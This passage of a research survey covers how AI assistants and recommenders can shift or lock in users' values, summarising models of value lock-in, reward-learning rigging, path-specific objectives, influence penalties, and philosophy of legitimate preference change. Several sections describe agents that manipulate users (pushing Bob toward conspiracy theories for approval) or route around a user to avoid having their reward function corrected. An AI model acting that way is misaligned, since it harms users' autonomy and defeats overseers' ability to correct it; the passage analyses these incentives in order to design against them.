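| α = 0 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| α = 0.1 | 324 | 98 | 56 |
| α = 0.5 | 1,258 | 287 | 93 |

In another simulation, the change was 1.5 and the run ended 120 steps later. The paper describes the population with α = 0.5 as trapped, but according to the equations, a user with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 would still be recovering then, with 37 per cent of the distance to go, compared with 6 per cent for α = 0.1. The paper's appendix proves that any disturbance eventually dies away if the parameters are positive and fixed. Value lock-in in the basic model is therefore slow recovery, which can still be serious if the next change comes before people have adjusted to the last one.

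Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the assistant should weaken its pull and update its record faster when the user is far from E. Weakening the pull alone is not enough, because the old record draws the user back once the pull returns. But no assistant can observe E, and the researchers accept that a real system would need some substitute for it. Updating the record faster doesn't require knowing E, but it makes the assistant overreact to noise.

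### Across a population

People in the simulations also move towards the average values of their contacts. If everyone faces the same E, these social ties don't change the population's average, because when two people move towards each other, their shifts cancel out. Ties do help people keep up when individuals' values vary a lot at random, because averaging removes some of the error.

Ties between groups with different needs can do harm. If E is +1 for one group and −1 for another, strong ties bring everyone close to 0, which suits neither. The assistants don't cause this merging, because as long as E doesn't change, their records come to match their users and the assistants' pull disappears.

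The pull remains if the record also contains values chosen by the developer. Suppose the record moves towards a fixed set of such values as fast as it moves towards the user, with α = 0.1 and the other rates as before. A user without social ties then settles permanently halfway between E and the developer's values. In this extension, the assistant holds people near the developer's position rather than near their own past.

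Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, study a similar fixed pull from AI that edits what people write to each other. They asked nine language models to draft or improve posts on contested topics while preserving the meaning. All nine shifted the opinions expressed, for example towards gun control, though not on every topic. In their network model, the AI acts like an invisible neighbour whose opinion never changes. Small shifts add up because people respond to edited posts and the AI then edits their responses. If everyone starts with the same opinion and keeps giving that starting opinion a weight of 20 per cent, an AI that moves each message 10 per cent of the way to its own position eventually moves the population 29 per cent of the way there.

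The effect also depends on whose records are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues gave 10 per cent of a population out-of-date records. In a random network, the whole population tracked E about 10 per cent less well, but the loss was much larger in a network with a few highly connected people when those people had the out-of-date records.

Institutions respond to what people value, so a population whose values lag can slow change in the circumstances it is supposed to adapt to. The researchers call this "double stagnation". Suppose E moves towards the population's average values at a rate of 0.05 per step while outside forces push it forward. With the usual λ and w, E advances at half the speed of the outside forces if there is no pull, and at a third of their speed if α = 0.1. A measure that compares people only with current institutions would miss part of the delay.

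### A model with a point of no return

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, users share one AI and all try to estimate the same fact. The AI pools their beliefs and reports the result, which the users treat as independent evidence even though it includes their own earlier opinions. The users therefore count the same evidence twice, the AI learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

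The group never converges on the truth if the number of users, multiplied by the AI's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the AI, is above 1. Confidence then grows too fast for new observations to correct it. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough. The researchers acknowledge that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, and that fact-checking and the AI's own sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

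Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 language-model agents that repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four controversial topics. Each time, the agents ended in near-agreement on an extreme view. The evidence from people is weaker. In about a year of ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 users, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages tended to turn downwards after model updates. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because other things may have changed at the same time.

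The two models describe different dangers. Personal assistants with up-to-date records would reduce the lag in the DeepMind model, but Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

### If the assumptions change

In the DeepMind model, E is by definition the best set of values to hold, so any delay in reaching it is a loss. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this is wrong when society moves in a harmful direction, for example when it erodes human rights. An assistant that remembered Bob as a sceptic might slow his slide into conspiracy theories, and Alice asked hers to hold her to her diet. If E is only where a person's experience is leading them, the assistant still lags behind, but it no longer follows that the lag harms them.

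The researchers also prove that the total loss rises with α, so having no pull is best. They come close to assuming this result, because the pull in their model is always toward the past and the assistant never helps the user learn. If the assistant did help, and doubled w to 0.1, the lag with α = 0.1 would be 0.04, the same as without the pull. If instead half of what the user learned about the world came from the assistant's old record, the lag would be 0.18.

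Making the pull proportional to distance is another simplification, since people may ignore advice that is far from their own views. In *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (2025), everyone converges if all users heed the AI, but separate camps can persist if people heed it only when it is close to what they already think. Under the second rule, a user whose values shifted a long way after a shock could stop being influenced by the record. A user whose values drift gradually would still be influenced, because the record stays within 0.02 of the user and suggestions based on it always seem reasonable. The result for slow trends is therefore more robust to this simplification than the recovery times are.

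The model's parameter values are chosen, not estimated from human data, but other studies give some idea of λ. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on simulated users with six months of conversation, in which a life event changed a preference but the user never stated the new one. Every model chose the outdated preference more often than it would have if its errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers, and the best model answered 52.8 per cent of questions correctly. (The test kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history.) Adding one sentence stating the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points. In *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a similar test, the best model scored 55.2 per cent, and models often found the newer evidence but failed to act on it. An assistant may therefore learn quickly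 when told about a change but slowly when it has to infer one, which is a problem for users who haven't noticed that they are changing.

Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Of the planned events that took place, 17.5 per cent were followed by changes of three points or more, on a seven-point scale, in at least two of six related preferences. Some of this may be noise in the ratings, but it suggests that sudden changes deserve as much attention as steady drift.

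There is much less evidence about α. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short talks with a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements, and that the shift lasted at least 14 days. But the researchers had built that chatbot to persuade, whereas the assistant in the model only reflects the user's own past. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) came closer to the right comparison in *Tailored to you*. They randomly assigned 992 people to assistants that remembered earlier conversations, drew on a survey about the user or had no personal information, and had them discuss relationships every day for five days. Perceptions of the AI's usefulness and closeness changed mainly because of repeated use, not personalisation. The trial did not measure whether people's values changed more slowly when the assistant remembered them. Estimating α would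 take a longer trial in which some assistants keep an old record of their users and others keep a current one.

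## Designs that remove or limit the incentive to influence

Under real-time reward, an agent converts Bob because his later approval counts towards its total reward. A designer could shorten the agent's horizon, or forbid all influence as constrained real-time reward does, but either change rules out much of what makes an assistant useful. ParetoUD often leaves inaction as the only option. Other designs keep long-term planning but change whose future ratings the agent counts, or limit how far it may change the person.

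### Planning for a reward that will change

Strotz's 1955 paper on inconsistent plans also describes how people can respond to them. Suppose someone plans in January to save their June bonus, but will want to spend it when June comes. Economists now call this person *naive* if they don't foresee the change, and so make the plan and then break it. A *sophisticated* planner foresees the change and either commits in advance, for example by signing the money over to a pension, or chooses the best plan among those they will actually follow.

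An artificial agent whose reward function may change can be either kind of planner. Everitt and colleagues examine *current-reward optimisation*, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. At step k, the agent scores the whole future with the reward function it has now:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R_{\theta_k}(s_t)$$

An ordinary agent scores each step t with R_{θ_t}, so it can gain by making its later reward functions easier to satisfy. A current-reward agent gains nothing by doing this, because it scores all future steps with its current reward function. Later reward functions still affect how it will act, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this into account from agents that ignore it.

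A simplified version of their grid of rocks and diamonds shows the difference. The agent's reward function mistakenly gives one point for each rock delivered and subtracts one for each diamond. A short path leads past the user, who will swap the two values, and a longer path avoids the user. The agent has time to deliver four objects by the short path or three by the long one. The table gives the agent's forecast for each path, scored with the current reward function.

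| Agent | Short path, past the user | Long path, around the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the coming correction (naive) | 4 rocks, +4 | 3 rocks, +3 |
| Foresees the correction (sophisticated) | 4 diamonds, −4 | 3 rocks, +3 |

The naive agent takes the short path, the user corrects its reward function, and it delivers four diamonds, as its designers intended. The sophisticated agent goes around the user and delivers three rocks. Neither agent has a reason to rewrite the reward function itself, whereas an ordinary agent in the original grid sets the value of both objects to +1 and collects everything.

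If Alice's assistant were a sophisticated current-reward agent, it would have a reason in March to keep her worried about her health so that it would still be ordering salads in October, which would result in reward lock-in. A naive assistant would follow her wishes on each date without resisting changes in them, but it wouldn't prepare for those changes either, so in March it might spend her food budget for the year on a salad subscription she can't cancel. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

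Developers may end up with a naive or a sophisticated agent without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values an action as if the best available actions will follow, may produce naive agents, while some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions that do follow, may produce sophisticated ones. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows more generally that three common training objectives favour the same policies in an ordinary MDP but can favour different ones when something modifies the agent's actions.

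The guarantee for the naive agent assumes that its reward function is *private*, meaning that the function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. A file on the agent's computer can meet this condition, but Alice's preferences can't, because she acts on them. If her March reward function favours a year of healthy meals, the assistant can raise its score by keeping her keen on salad, because the score depends on what she eats. The design removes the incentive to change Alice so that she judges by an easier standard, but not the incentive to change her so that the assistant does better by her current one.

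### Learning what a person wants without steering the answer

An assistant that learns Alice's reward function from her answers can also influence which answers it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which of two careers to choose. Whatever the parent says becomes the child's reward function. Becoming a banker, the easier goal, yields a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", while becoming a doctor yields 1 if the answer is "doctor".

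They define two properties that a good learning process should have. It is *unriggable* if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it can expect to learn:

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h)\,R\quad\text{is the same for every policy }\pi$$

Here h is the complete record of the agent's actions and observations, and the condition must also hold from any point partway through. The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment μ settle how likely each reward function is, and the record only provides evidence about which environment the agent is in:

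$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the reverse does not always hold. The child's knowledge of the parents determines which of these properties the process has.

| What the parents would say | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer, "banker" or "doctor" with equal chance | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
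| Independent answers, each "banker" or "doctor" with equal chance | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that already existed. If their answers are independent, the mother might favour banking and the father medicine. The child would then become a banker by asking her and a doctor by asking him, so nothing in the environment determines which career is right. The expected rewards don't show this, because the child can't tell in advance what each parent would say.

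If the child knows that the parents disagree, it can ask the parent whose answer will lead to more reward. It would even give up 5 points to ask the mother instead of the father, since it would end up with 10 − 5 = 5 points rather than 1, although both possible reward functions count giving up those points as a pure loss.

A chess example shows why it isn't enough for a process to be unriggable. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each function still has a 50 per cent chance of being used, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and loses on purpose.

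If Alice's assistant learns from what she says in October, its learning process is riggable, because months of conversation have affected her answer. Armstrong and colleagues propose a *counterfactual* method, in which the agent uses the reward function it would have learned under some fixed policy. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Alice's assistant would have to estimate what she would have said in October after conversations that never took place.

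An agent that cannot influence what it learns about a user's preferences may still have an incentive to learn it sooner. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more. They also discuss agents that treat the user's preferences as fixed but unknown, and each answer as evidence about them. Such an agent may ignore a real correction if it has a poor model of how answers relate to preferences.

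Uninfluenceable learning also does not settle which self's wishes the agent should learn. An assistant could learn what ambitious Derek wants without influencing him, and then help him become a poet, even though he would then be unhappy.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) show in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that several of these designs work in the same way. They divide the state into an ordinary part and a *delicate* part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be delicate, for example. The agent may respond to the delicate part but should have no incentive to control it.

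To score a possible action a, the agent:

1. chooses a default action ā and predicts how the delicate state Z would develop after it
2. predicts how everything else would develop after a, while assuming that Z develops as in step 1
3. adds up the reward in this mixed scenario

It then picks the action with the highest expected score:

$$\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

U is the total reward, and Z_ā is how the delicate state would develop after the default action. Since Z_ā doesn't depend on the agent's chosen action a, the agent gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing the delicate state.

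In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent would have to push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay where they are, so by its calculation pushing gains nothing, and it takes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It also does so after pushing them in by accident, which happened occasionally in a version that acted at random 10 per cent of the time.

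Current-reward optimisation is a special case in which the delicate state is the reward function and the agent assumes it will not change. In the counterfactual method, the agent assumes the reward function will develop as it would have under a fixed policy.

All of these designs remove the incentive to influence a delicate state, but they are safe only if that state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable and delicate state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. They add that stability seems hard to prove.

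Bob's beliefs are not stable in this sense. An agent that treats them as delicate, maximises his real-time ratings and uses inaction as the default leaves Bob alone if he is a sceptic. If he is already a believer, it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, as a myopic agent would. The agent gains nothing from keeping him a believer, but the content he rates highly also has that effect.

Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in the toy news recommender built by David Krueger and colleagues, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, assuming that a recommender may fairly win loyalty through good service. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in interests but did not stop it, and it did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused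 more because they showed users the same topics more often.

Krueger and colleagues had proposed regularly moving each recommender to a new group of users, so that it benefits less from changes it has caused. In this test, moving the recommenders slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because the recommendations became more accurate.

A path-specific objective is also difficult to calculate for real people. It combines what happens after one action with a delicate state that would have followed a different action, and experiments alone can't identify that combination except for effects within a single step. A designer therefore needs further assumptions or a simulator of the user.

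### Penalising departures from natural drift

In their 2022 study of recommenders, Carroll and colleagues showed how to learn such a simulator from records of what users saw and chose. The method infers preferences with an assumed rule for how people choose:

$$P(x\mid s,u)\ \propto\ P(x\text{ in }s)\,e^{\beta\,x\cdot u}$$

Here P(x in s) is how common item x is in the list s that the user sees, and x · u measures how well the item matches the user's preferences u. A larger β makes the user more likely to pick the best match.

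A neural network predicts a user's next preferences from their history. During training, the choice rule turns this prediction into probabilities for the next choice, and the network is adjusted to make the recorded choice more likely. To test a new recommender, the simulation has it pick a list, draws a choice from the simulated user, adds both to the history and repeats. The network was trained on 7,500 histories of ten steps each, and it predicted preferences almost as well as a method given the exact way the users' preferences changed.

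They then trained recommenders to maximise a sum of three ratings of the items that users chose:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big(r(u_t^{\pi},\pi)+\nu_1\,r(u_0,\pi)+\nu_2\,r(u_t^{\text{rnd}},\pi)\Big)\right]$$

Here r(u, π) measures how well the items chosen under recommender π match preferences u. The user's current preferences are u_t^π, their initial preferences are u_0, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations are u_t^rnd. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of the penalty for moving users away from what they would like under their initial preferences and after natural drift. The experiments weighted all three r terms equally. Unlike constrained real-time reward, this objective lets the recommender influence users somewhat if that increases engagement enough.

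The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated users (rounding explains small differences in the sums).

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

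The long-term recommender with the penalty has the highest sum, which is unsurprising because the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. Its users' preferences also visibly stayed closer to their initial and natural ones, which is stronger evidence for the penalty. The rating by current preferences fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. The paper describes this loss of engagement as slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

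These recommenders learned by interacting directly with the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. Training them in the learned simulator instead worked nearly as well. The true sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, while the simulator's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17. The simulator therefore ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its estimate was more than twice the true figure for the unpenalised one, which developers would most need to detect.

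Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would benefit from shifting users' preferences, which may not be true of every real platform. The method also depends on an assumed rule for how users choose, though moderate errors in that rule did little harm in their tests. The penalty applies to good influence as well as bad.

### Constraints on how a person may change

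Kanwal and Tran use limits instead of a penalty when their system maximises its estimate of a person's well-being. One of these limits, *bounded influence*, compares the person with how they would have developed under a baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B,\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all }t$$

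Here θ_t is the person's preferences, d is a measure of distance, B is a budget for the whole period, and δ_max is a limit at each step. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, so the baseline need not be inaction.

δ_max is meant to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any one time, so it allows a sudden jump of δ_max. The budget adds up the distance at every step, so a small lasting change can use more of it than a large brief one. For example, a distance of 0.1 for 100 steps uses 10, while a distance of 1 for five steps uses 5.

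A more serious weakness is that Δ compares averages. Suppose θ is 0 when Bob is a sceptic and 1 when he is a believer, and he would remain a sceptic under the baseline. A policy with a 10 per cent chance of converting him gives an average θ of 0.1. With δ_max at 0.1 and a large enough budget, a recommender could convert one in ten people like Bob. If it pushed equal numbers of moderates to opposite extremes, the average might not move. Comparing the full range of outcomes, as constrained real-time reward does, would detect both effects.

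Another constraint, *reflective endorsement*, asks whether the person accepts what happened when they look back on it:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole trajectory τ, according to their final preferences θ_T. It is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. The tolerance ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the system is allowed to cause.

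The system can produce this endorsement itself, because its policy helps determine θ_T. For example, influenced Bob has zero dissatisfaction with constant influence. When a policy would fail the test, the system can satisfy the constraint either by treating the person better or by turning them into someone who doesn't mind. Kanwal and Tran mention that endorsement could instead cover a period of time. This would include earlier selves, but a system that acts early enough could have changed most of them too.

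Bounded influence guards against manufactured endorsement if its limits are tight. *Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors that shape a person's preferences do not grow on average, so it would count against converting Bob if the conspiracy theories are false. It would not help someone like Derek, whose preferences can change without a factual mistake. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper values, and to keep the person's options open when the system is unsure what the person wants.

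Kanwal and Tran don't specify the tolerances, the distance measure or the baseline, and they acknowledge that choosing them involves value judgements. Without a rule about who sets them, the developer will, and a developer that earns money from engagement has a reason to set them loosely. Letting users choose is more attractive, but it brings back the problem of changing preferences. If Alice can relax her limits later, her assistant may have influenced her decision to do so. If she can't, the limits she chose in March will still bind her in October, even if her preferences have changed.

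### How much foresight a user needs

A person can also try to steer the system. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* calculates how far ahead they must look for this to be worthwhile. In its model, people spend longer on a tempting kind of item, but some get more value from a second kind. For example, someone who is working may want calm music but get drawn into songs by a favourite singer. The algorithm maximises listening time and updates its estimate of the user's type after each response.

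Let r_a be the value to the user of the tempting item and r_b the higher value of the other. If enough other users really do prefer the tempting item, the algorithm shows it by default. Someone who always accepts it gets r_a at every step. Someone who refuses it once gets nothing at that step and r_b from then on, because in the model people who prefer the tempting item never refuse it, so one refusal is enough to identify the user. If the user discounts each further step by a factor γ, refusing pays when

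$$\frac{\gamma\,r_b}{1-\gamma}>\frac{r_a}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}>\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

The user's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ). With r_b = 10, they need to look more than two steps ahead if r_a = 5, and more than ten if r_a = 9. The closer the tempting item is in value to the one they want, the further ahead they need to look to refuse it. A user with too short a horizon accepts it every time, and the algorithm never learns that they wanted something else. Their loss at each step may be small, but it continues for as long as they use the platform.

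A button that lets users show disinterest at a small cost c would help. They could then send a clear signal without always giving up the tempting item. The required horizon becomes

$$\frac{r_b-(q\,r_a-c)}{r_b-r_a}$$

where q is the time people spend on the valuable item divided by the time they spend on the tempting one. The formula applies when c is less than q·r_a. If people spend twice as long on the tempting item, then q = 0.5. With r_b = 10, r_a = 9 and c = 1, the horizon falls from 10 steps to 6.5. A platform could add such a button without changing its objective, though it would lose some engagement from users who would otherwise have given in.

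The model assumes that users know what they value and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each kind of user behaves. Real users would have to find out by trial and error whether a refusal has any effect. The model also keeps users' interests fixed throughout a session, so recommendations never change them. If they did, foresight would not protect Bob, because once he believed in conspiracy theories, he would use it to steer the recommender towards more of them.

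## Which preference changes are legitimate

Limits on an agent's influence work only if we know which changes in a person are acceptable, and that cannot be determined from the structure of a DR-MDP. Philosophers have proposed several tests. Some compare how a person's different selves rate the result, while others depend on how the change came about.

Suppose Hana is fourteen, loves pop songs and has an AI music tutor. A year later she loves Bartók's string quartets, finds her old playlist dull and is glad that she changed. This could have happened in several ways:

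- *Requested lessons:* Hana hears her cousin's quartet rehearse, suspects that she is missing something and asks the tutor to help her hear it.
- *Hidden lessons:* Hana asks for help with pop songs. The tutor slips Bartók into her exercises without telling her, because pupils with that taste keep their subscriptions longer.
- *Limited library:* The tutor has no licence for pop songs, and after some months Hana stops missing them.

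| Test | Requested lessons | Hidden lessons | Limited library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do her selves, weighted together, rate the new life above the old one? | Passes | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |
| Is she glad afterwards? | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Did she form the taste while her old music was still available? | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Did she want to have a different taste? | Passes | Fails | Fails |
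| Did she steer the change, and could she have stopped it? | Passes | Fails | Doubtful |

### Whether past wishes still count

Once Hana loves Bartók, her earlier love of pop songs might still give the tutor a reason to teach them. Parfit thinks this depends largely on what kind of desire it was and how it ended. Some desires are conditional on still having them later. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they still feel like swimming then. Hana's wish to play certain songs is probably similar, so it lapses when she tires of them. Other desires are unconditional. Parfit imagines hearing a stranger on a train describe her ambitions and strongly wanting her to succeed, although he knows the feeling won't last.

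People also lose desires by changing their minds about what is worth wanting. Parfit thinks they can usually ignore the old desire, because it rested on a judgement they now reject. The exception is someone who believes their ideals have decayed, and who should therefore give more weight to what they used to value.

That leaves unconditional desires that faded, such as Parfit's wish to be a poet. Few people think this wish still gave him a reason to write poems after it faded. But if a desire can count for nothing because it is past, it is hard to explain why a future desire, which is not present either, should count in full. This is awkward for any objective that adds up how well a person's desires at different times are satisfied, on the ground that timing makes no difference.

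Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that past selves can have a claim on present decisions because of what they gave up. In his example, Blandine spent years practising instruments instead of seeing her friends because she wanted to play in a band. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study particle physics. She could not have won her university place without her earlier selves' sacrifices. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable for her to give their wishes some weight, much as a student might consider the hopes of a dead grandmother who made sacrifices for the student's education.

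A request that conflicts with someone's old values may not mean that the values have changed. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed. On Pettigrew's reading, Bill still holds his old values, but terror interferes with his acting on them, as a craving does when someone on a diet reaches for chocolate. If a craving interferes in the same way when Alice orders fast food, her assistant would respect her present values by refusing the order. But her message would look the same if her values had changed.

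### Weighting a person's selves

Pettigrew treats a person as something like a company whose members are their past, present and future selves. The present self decides on behalf of them all. It relies on its own beliefs about what will happen, but ranks outcomes by a weighted average of the selves' ratings:

$$U(o)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,U_i(o),\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

Here U_i(o) is the rating that the self at time i gives to the whole outcome o, and α_i is that self's weight. Only the ratings of selves who would exist in o count.

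Suppose Hana's ratings in the hidden lessons are as follows.

| Outcome | Hana now | Hana in a year, if this happens |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her pop songs | 6 | 6 |
| She comes to love Bartók | 2 | 8 |

If present Hana has weight α and later Hana has weight 1 − α, pop songs score 6 and Bartók scores 2α + 8(1 − α) = 8 − 6α. Bartók therefore scores higher when α is below one third. With equal weights, Bartók scores 5, so the tutor should leave Hana's taste alone. If later Hana counts three times as much as present Hana, Bartók scores 6.5 and the tutor should change her taste.

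With equal weights, each self's share depends on how many selves there are. If Hana has sixty more years ahead of her and each year counts as one self, her present self has less than 2 per cent of the weight, so almost any lasting change that her later selves enjoy will outweigh her present preferences. Pettigrew denies that rationality requires equal weights, because they could alienate people from their own decisions. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one through sacrifices, shared memories and beliefs, or shared values. This would protect Hana's present taste to some degree, since a later self who loves Bartók and finds pop dull is more distant from her than one who still loves pop. But Pettigrew offers these connections only as considerations to reflect on, finds almost no rational constraints on the weights, and describes the few that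 remain as closer to moral ones.

The same rule gives a threshold for Bob. Over three steps, natural Bob rates constant influence −300 and influenced Bob rates it 300, so its weighted score is 300 − 600α, where α is natural Bob's weight. Inaction scores 30, so the agent converts Bob if natural Bob has less than 45 per cent of the weight. If each step has equal weight, natural Bob has a third, because he is present only at the first step.

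Like real-time reward, the rule needs a common scale for the ratings of different selves. Pettigrew also shows that the rule's result can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes, and proposes including every detail that any of the selves will ever care about. A tutor would then have to know what Hana may come to hear in a quartet before she hears it.

Pettigrew's rule is also for people making their own decisions. A tutor that set Hana's weights would be deciding for her how much her present self matters. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered the questions that preference change raises about autonomy.

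### Experiences that nobody can judge in advance

Hana cannot check the 8 in the table, because she doesn't yet know what it is like to love Bartók. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) illustrates this difficulty with a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends have become vampires, and they say that life now has a meaning they cannot explain to a human. You cannot compare the two lives because you know only one of them, and your friends' advice reflects their preferences as vampires.

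A *transformative experience* teaches someone what it is like to have it, something they could not have learned otherwise, and also changes their core preferences. Tasting durian for the first time teaches someone what it tastes like but leaves their core preferences unchanged, whereas Paul thinks having a child is transformative. Paul imagines a happily childless person who reads research showing that people like them rate parenthood far higher once they become parents. If this person maximises expected satisfaction, they should have a child, which means replacing their present self with one who has different preferences. Paul finds this alienating and concludes that people should make such choices by asking whether they want to discover who they will become.

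Hana can ask herself that question without knowing the answer to the other one. She wants to find out when she requests the lessons, but when the lessons are hidden, the tutor makes the choice for her, and her later enjoyment doesn't change this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes replies from several philosophers who think Paul exaggerates how little people can know. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has evidence about parenthood. Amy Kind argues that imagining an unfamiliar experience is a matter of degree, so a person with a good imagination can draw on babysitting to imagine parenthood. Hana has probably come to like something she once disliked, such as olives, and she should be able to learn a little from that about coming to like Bartók.

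Sarah Moss's argument bears more directly on systems that learn from other people's data. If half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, a pregnant woman can put her own chances at 50 per cent only if she can rule out being an exception. Among women who decline an epidural, for instance, the figure might be 10 per cent. The same doubt applies to Carroll and colleagues' procedure for learning reward functions from pooled data. The tutor could learn from such data that most of its pupils came to love quartets, but the pupils who stayed long enough to be included may be the ones who were likely to love them anyway.

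### Why later approval proves little

Hana is glad in all three versions of the story, so we cannot use her gladness to tell them apart. Cass Sunstein has long defended "nudges", small changes in how people encounter their options, and wants them to make people better off by their own judgement. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017), he admits that this standard is ambiguous. It works when a nudge helps people act on clear preferences they already have, or when people have trouble with self-control. It gives no single answer when the nudge itself shapes people's preferences and they would be content with either outcome.

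Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes a reply in which the economist Robert Sugden discusses Thomas, who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor nudges him. Sugden thinks it is a mistake to say that the nudge changes Thomas's preferences, since the doctor may only have drawn his attention to the operation's benefits. Whether or not the nudge changes his preferences, Thomas's later contentment doesn't show which advice was better.

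Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, reach the same conclusion about life-changing decisions. People might be happy with either choice, so their own judgement does not determine what a law or policy should encourage. Paul and Sunstein suggest that asking which outcome is better for the person's welfare might settle the question, although the goods in two very different lives may have no common measure.

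Pettigrew explains what is wrong with the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it". Suppose the tutor turns Hana into a snob who rates her life with Bartók 3 and a life with pop songs 0. She is glad she changed, because 3 is more than 0. But if she had kept her pop songs, she would have rated that life 6. The relevant comparison, which she doesn't make, is between 3 and 6.

A person can be right to choose an option even if they will then prefer the alternative. In Pettigrew's example, a cafeteria offers two menus. The first is a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, followed by the sorbet. The second is a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, followed by the chocolate. You would wish for chocolate after choosing the first menu, and be glad you didn't get lemon after choosing the second. The first is still plainly better, because you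 eat something you love instead of something you hate.

Psychology gives another reason for doubt. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that after a choice, people often value what they chose more and what they rejected less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A fourteen-year-old's musical taste may well be uncertain, and if so, some of her approval would have followed any choice.

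### Tastes that fit what is available

In the limited library, Hana came to love Bartók while her tutor had no pop songs to offer. Jon Elster wrote about this kind of change in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster called a preference *adaptive* if it adjusts to what a person can get without their intending it, and he distinguished this from deliberate self-change and from learning. If Hana has merely adapted, she will probably go back to pop songs when they return to the library, but if she has learned to hear something in Bartók, she should still hear it then.

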